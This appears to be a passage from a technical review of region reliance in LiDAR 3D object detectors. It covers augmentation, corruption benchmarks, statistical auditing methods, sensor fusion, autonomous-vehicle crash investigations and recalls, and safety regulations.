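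Pasting cars into training scenes helped PointPillars on every test Lehner and colleagues ran. Without it, precision fell from 77.1% to 74.1% on KITTI, from 40.9% to 37.9% on Waymo, and from 65.2% to 50.4% on the intact ordinary cars in CrashD. Pasted cars appear against many backgrounds, which should make a detector rely less on typical surroundings and more on the car.

But pasting ignores what should block the sensor's view, and it also puts some objects in odd places. *Resolving Class Imbalance for LiDAR-based Object Detector by Dynamic Weight Average* (2022) gives the example of pedestrians on roads meant for vehicles, and proposes pasting objects in places that suit them.

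*Context-Aware Data Augmentation for LIDAR 3D Object Detection* (2022) places objects only in free space and reports better accuracy than ordinary pasting, especially for pedestrians and cyclists. *Real-Aug* attributes the limited success of pasting on nuScenes and Waymo to unrealistic scan patterns. Both papers are consistent with the idea that random pasting trains detectors to associate objects with the wrong surroundings. But the free-space method also controls how much objects hide one another, so its gains can't be attributed to the surroundings alone.

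### A geometric shortcut in pretraining

A network can also learn general features from unlabelled point clouds before it is trained for a particular task. *Sonata* (2025) reports that earlier methods for this kind of pretraining suffer from a "geometric shortcut", in which the network relies on easy cues such as a point's height or the direction a surface faces. In one illustration, it measures how similar the network's features at other points are to those at a point on the arm of a sofa.

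This finding concerns learned features rather than detection. A detector built on such features might have the same weakness, but training on labelled boxes might also remove it, since height alone isn't enough to tell a car from a hedge.

### Measuring reliance before and after

A detector can become more accurate after retraining without relying on more of the object. The following table extends the earlier invented example, in which deleting a car's roof hurt detection more than deleting a matched patch elsewhere. It gives recall before retraining and for two possible outcomes of retraining.

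| Detector | Intact | Roof deleted | Matched patch deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Outcome A | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.84 |
| Outcome B | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.84 |

Recall on intact cars improves equally in both outcomes. But in outcome A, deleting the roof still lowers recall by 0.20 more than deleting the patch does, as before. In outcome B, the difference is only 0.02, so the detector has largely stopped depending on the roof in particular.

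Choi and colleagues come closest to this test, because they deleted part of each object and tested detectors both with and without special training. They deleted random dense areas, so the results can't show whether dependence on any particular part changed. Lehner and colleagues deleted random individual points from inside the boxes. Removing 10% of those points lowered PointPillars' precision by 6.6 points before it was trained on deformed cars and by 5.7 afterwards. That difference is small compared with the gains on CrashD.

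Schinagl and colleagues compared attribution maps before and after retraining PointPillars without intensity values, but they removed one type of input rather than altering the cars in the training data.

The standard and dropout-trained versions of PointPillars would be a good pair for a full comparison, using both attribution maps and matched deletions. The maps alone could mislead because OccAM scores points by deleting most of a scan, and the dropout-trained version was trained on cars with pieces missing. Its map might change because the masked scans are more like its training data, even if it still uses intact cars in the same way. The deletions should therefore have shapes that neither version was trained on. The comparison should also include sparse fake objects, to check whether the dropout-trained version simply detects objects on weaker evidence.

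## What region reliance means for testing and auditing driving systems

Engineers usually compare a new detector with the old one by average precision on a standard test set. This score reveals little about whether a detector relies on one part of an object. Suppose one car in 200 lacks a cue that all the others have. One detector finds 90% of cars with or without the cue, while another finds 90% of the cars with it and none of the cars without it. Their recall on the whole test set is 90.0% and 89.6%, a gap that could easily come from chance differences between training runs.

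The ATLAS benchmark of Zhang and colleagues shows that average scores can barely change even when a detector often fails on targeted objects. Removing the points in a 20-degree sector made CenterPoint miss virtually every targeted car, but its mAP fell only from 65.7% to 62.4%. MSF-8f detected 54% of the densest fake cars as real, but its mAP fell only from 74.4% to 74.1%. Each altered scan had a single target, and stretches of altered scans alternated with unaltered ones, so the average mostly reflected ordinary objects.

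### What corruption benchmarks add

Corruption benchmarks test detectors on scans with simulated faults, such as fog, noise or missing points. For *Benchmarking Robustness of 3D Object Detection to Common Corruptions in Autonomous Driving* (2023), Dong, Kang and colleagues designed 27 kinds of fault, each with five levels of severity, and applied them to the KITTI, nuScenes and Waymo datasets. Some faults affect the whole scene, and others affect only the points inside objects' boxes. The table gives average precision on KITTI cars of moderate difficulty, averaged over the five severities.

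| Detector | Unaltered | Whole scene thinned | Pieces cut from objects | Objects sheared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SECOND | 81.6 | 80.2 | 68.3 | 41.6 |
| PointPillars | 78.4 | 76.5 | 61.8 | 39.6 |
| PointRCNN | 80.6 | 80.4 | 67.9 | 39.8 |
| Part-A² | 82.5 | 80.5 | 75.1 | 37.1 |
| PV-RCNN | 84.4 | 82.8 | 72.3 | 47.7 |
| 3DSSD | 80.0 | 77.7 | 73.2 | 26.6 |

Thinning the whole scene lowered the detectors' scores by at most 2.4 points, while cutting pieces out of objects lowered them by between 6.8 and 16.6. The two faults may have removed very different numbers of LiDAR points from each car, so the location of the missing LiDAR points is only one possible reason for the difference.

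Part-A², which was trained to predict where each LiDAR point lies on its object, lost 7.4 points to the cuts, compared with 13.3 for SECOND. This fits the idea that Part-A² uses more of the car. But 3DSSD, which had no such training, lost even less, and Part-A² did worse than SECOND on sheared objects.

Cutting out pieces comes closest to a test of region reliance, but the benchmark reports only an average over all the cuts. Suppose one detector misses a car only when the cut removes the roof edge, which happens one time in ten, and another misses one car in ten wherever the cut falls. Both miss 10% of cars, although only the first relies on the roof edge.

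Faults that affect the whole scene reveal even less about which regions a detector relies on. *Evaluating the Impact of Weather-Induced Sensor Occlusion on BEVFusion* (Kumar, Brophy and colleagues, 2025) imitated fog and rain by randomly deleting up to 90% of the points in nuScenes scans. Deleting 90% of the points from the car's rear at 10 m in the earlier example leaves about 110, spread across the whole rear. The same rear would return about as many points at 32 m, so deleting 90% at random works much like moving every object about three times further away.

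Later benchmarks have mostly added sensors and combinations of faults. *MSC-Bench* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tests six LiDAR-camera detectors under 16 faults, including failures of both sensors at once, but none of the faults targets a part of an object. *Provisioning Robust and Efficient LiDAR Perception for Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses one validation set that mixes six faults. Its method for making detectors more robust raised SECOND's average precision on moderate-difficulty KITTI cars in this set from 62.2% to 67.1%. A single figure for the mixture doesn't show which faults the detector learned to handle or which parts of a car it relies on.

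Results from the benchmarks also conflict on whether a good score on ordinary scans predicts robustness. In 2023, Dong and colleagues found a strong correlation between accuracy on ordinary scans and accuracy under faults. In *MSC-Bench*, Is-Fusion had the best ordinary score (74.0 on a nuScenes measure that combines mAP with box errors) but kept only 62% of it under faults, while CMT started at 72.9 and kept 67%. These measures differ, because a detector that starts higher has an advantage when accuracy under faults is compared directly. That difference can't fully explain the conflict, though, because CMT also had the higher average score under faults, at about 49 compared with 46 for Is-Fusion.

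### Auditing a detector region by region

Before testing a detector's region reliance, an auditor should write down which parts, object classes and conditions to test, and how large a drop in performance would count as a failure. Testing four parts of three classes at three distances makes 36 comparisons, and about two of them will look significant at the 5% level by chance alone. The choice of tests should also reflect where the car will drive. For example, Arizona and Florida don't require front licence plates, so a detector that relies on them would have to detect cars without them every day in those states.

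The auditor then deletes each part from real scans, using matched deletions and sparse fake objects as controls. The results should show separately whether the detector found each object (at a low IoU threshold such as 0.1), where it placed the box, and how well it judged the size. For the objects it found, the auditor can report the errors in the near face (in centimetres), the heading (in degrees), and each dimension. A single number can't replace these measurements, because a detector can do well on one and badly on another. FocalFormer3D misidentified relatively few objects when Chandorkar and colleagues attacked it by deleting points, but many of its remaining boxes pointed in badly wrong directions.

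Results also need to be reported separately for each object class and distance. Chandorkar and colleagues used distance bands of 0 to 20 m, 20 to 35 m and 35 to 50 m. Nearby objects withstood most attacks better, as they had expected, because more points fall on those objects. But attacks that shifted points or disrupted the network's internal features did about as much harm at every distance. An average over all distances could therefore hide a failure at 10 m, where the car has little time to react.

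The next step is to test real objects that lack the cue, such as convertibles with the top down and cars without plates. These are rare, which makes the sample size important. If the true miss rate is p, the chance of no misses in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 300 trials, this chance falls to 5% when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01.

If the detector finds all 300 objects, the 95% upper bound on its miss rate is about 1%. One miss would raise it to about 1.6%.

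The trials must be independent. A LiDAR that scans ten times a second collects 300 scans of a parked convertible in half a minute, but these are closer to one trial than to 300. The auditor needs about 300 different vehicles, preferably in different places. Even with the miss rate bounded at 1%, a fleet that passes 10,000 convertibles a year could miss up to 100 of them. Lowering the bound to 0.01% would take about 30,000 trials without a miss. Few auditors will find that many convertibles, so they still need to test by deleting points from scans of ordinary cars, even though this creates artificial shapes.

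After each retraining, the auditor should repeat the whole audit on scans that the developers kept out of the training data. Otherwise the detector may learn to handle only these particular holes. The auditor should also compare the old and new versions object by object. If the old version missed ten convertibles and the new one misses ten different ones, the miss rate is unchanged, but the retraining has introduced ten new failures.

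### From a missed box to the vehicle's behaviour

A self-driving car's software tracks objects over multiple scans and usually combines several sensors before deciding how to steer or brake, so many errors in individual detections never affect how the car drives.

How much tracking helps depends on why the detector missed the object. If it misses a car in 10% of scans at random, it will miss the same car in five successive scans once in 100,000. But if it misses a convertible because it has no roof, all five scans will have the same problem. Repeated scans then help mainly if the view changes. In one example from Kumar and colleagues, a LiDAR detector whose input had 90% of its points deleted missed an object and found it five samples later, when it was closer. At nuScenes' rate of two samples a second, that delay is 2.5 seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 35 m.

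Cameras can also fill in what the LiDAR detector misses. When Dong and colleagues cut pieces out of objects in nuScenes scans, the three LiDAR-only detectors lost between 9.7 and 14.5 points of mAP, while the three that also used cameras lost between 2.3 and 5.0. The camera images stayed intact, which is realistic for a car that has no roof but too favourable as a test of occlusion, since a parked van would block the camera's view as well.

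The benefit is smaller when the LiDAR loses whole areas of the scene. BEVFusion combines LiDAR and camera features in a single view from above. Its mAP fell from 68.5% to 27.2% when part of the LiDAR's field of view was missing, even though all its cameras were working.

Kumar and colleagues examined BEVFusion more closely, using random deletion. The table gives its mAP on nuScenes, in percent, with undamaged camera images.

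| LiDAR points deleted | LiDAR alone | LiDAR and cameras |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.7 | 68.5 |
| 30% | 62.6 | 67.3 |
| 60% | 56.9 | 64.0 |
| 80% | 48.1 | 59.1 |
| 90% | 34.1 | 50.1 |

They also left the LiDAR intact and blurred parts of the camera images in the pattern of dirt on a lens. The combined mAP fell by only 2.8 percentage points, to 65.7%, and they conclude that BEVFusion relies more on LiDAR. But deleting 90% of the LiDAR points is a much more drastic change than blurring parts of an image. Deleting 30% of them lowered the combined mAP by 1.3 percentage points, less than the blurring did. The single-sensor results are better evidence for their conclusion, since the cameras alone reached an mAP of only 35.6%, compared with 64.7% for the LiDAR alone.

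Even with 90% of the LiDAR points removed, the combined system did better than either sensor alone, so it was using both. This doesn't show how it would handle a car that lacks a familiar part, such as a convertible with its roof down. *SB-BEVFusion* (2026) adds a module for missing or corrupted sensor data and reports large improvements in extreme weather and after sensor failures. The module might not help much with the convertible, because the LiDAR data would be neither missing nor corrupted.

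Radar might help more because it detects a car's metal body and speed with or without a roof, but none of these fusion experiments included radar.

### Crash investigations and recalls

Crash reports need careful reading because perception failures and prediction failures can look alike. In a perception failure, the system misses an object or misjudges its type, position or size. In a prediction failure, it detects the object but misjudges where it will go.

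In March 2018, an Uber test vehicle killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's 2019 report, the driving system detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact and tracked her until the crash, but never identified her as a pedestrian. It labelled her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and whenever the label changed, it stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path. It also wasn't designed to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. The board found that the probable cause was the safety operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone, and that Uber's inadequate safety procedures contributed.

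The system detected the woman, but its labels for her changed, perhaps because a person pushing a bicycle has an unusual outline. The board did not determine which LiDAR points led to those labels.

Partial visibility contributed to a crash in San Francisco in March 2023, when a Cruise robotaxi ran into the back of an articulated bus. The robotaxi had detected both sections of the bus before the rear one blocked its view of the front one. Cruise said the software then relied on the predicted motion of the hidden front section instead of the observed motion of the rear section. The rear section was in plain view, so this was mainly a prediction failure.

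Waymo recalled its software in February 2024 after two of its robotaxis hit the same pickup truck in Phoenix, minutes apart, while a tow truck was pulling it backwards and at an angle across two lanes. Waymo said that its software had predicted the pickup's motion wrongly because of this mismatch in orientation. In May 2025, Waymo recalled the software of about 1,200 vehicles after collisions with chains, gates and similar barriers. The detector may have missed some of these barriers, since a chain returns very few LiDAR points, but the planner could also have treated a detected barrier as passable.

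No investigator or manufacturer appears to have publicly attributed a crash to a detector's reliance on one part of an object. This is only weak evidence that such crashes don't happen. Establishing the cause would require rerunning the detector on the recorded scans with parts of the object deleted or restored, and public investigations don't usually do this.

### What regulations and standards require

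On June 24, 2026, a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving systems. According to WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026), manufacturers must have an audited safety management system, show that the driving system poses no unreasonable risk, and monitor it after launch. The system must drive at least as well as a competent human, and the vehicle must record safety-relevant data. An official quoted in The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* expects the rules to enter into force in January 2027, although WAM gave a date about a month after the vote.

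The rules call for simulation, track tests, road trials and a safety case, which is a documented, evidence-based argument that the system is safe enough. They prescribe few specific tests. According to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations, Japan's representative told the forum in March 2026 that the drafts relied more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on "strict test methods and pass/fail criteria". GlobalAutoRegs also describes a draft guidance document, which explains the requirements without adding new ones.

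Manufacturers therefore seem largely free to decide which detector tests to include. The comparison with a human driver is a good reason to test for region reliance. Any competent driver recognises a convertible with its top down, so a system that hit one because its detector depended on points from the roof would clearly fall short of that standard.

The main technical standards are similarly open-ended. ISO 21448 (2022) covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken but the design isn't good enough for the situation. A detector that misses cars without roofs fits this description. Manufacturers are expected to look for the conditions that trigger such hazards. ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) covers the safety of AI components in road vehicles, including their training data. UL 4600 sets out what a safety case for an autonomous vehicle should address, and the EU's 2022 regulation on fully automated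 vehicles combines traffic scenarios with audits of the manufacturer. None of these appears to require matched deletions or any other test of a detector's reliance on particular parts of an object.

The UN requirement to record data could help investigators test for region reliance after a crash, but only if the vehicle stored the point clouds themselves and the manufacturer kept the exact version of the detector.

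### Attribution maps in a safety case

Reviewers have good reasons to give attribution maps little weight in a manufacturer's safety case, even though a map with high scores all over a car is easy to understand and looks reassuring. OccAM and FFAM, for example, attributed a car's heading to different points. A map also covers only the scans that someone chose to explain. A detector that uses every part of an ordinary car may still fail when one part is missing, and the map doesn't show how often this would happen. There is also no agreed score at which a map passes, whereas a reviewer can compare a miss rate with a limit on acceptable risk.

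The best argument for using maps is that they can reveal parts that nobody thought to include in a deletion test. For example, OccAM's maps revealed gaps in the ground points, which few people would have thought to test. Maps of false detections are useful for the same reason.

An auditor could therefore use maps to extend the list of parts and conditions, then measure the effect of each by deleting points and by testing real objects that lack the cue. The safety case would include the number of candidate cues identified from the maps and the results of the follow-up tests. Finding no new cues in a map would not count as evidence that the detector has no shortcuts.
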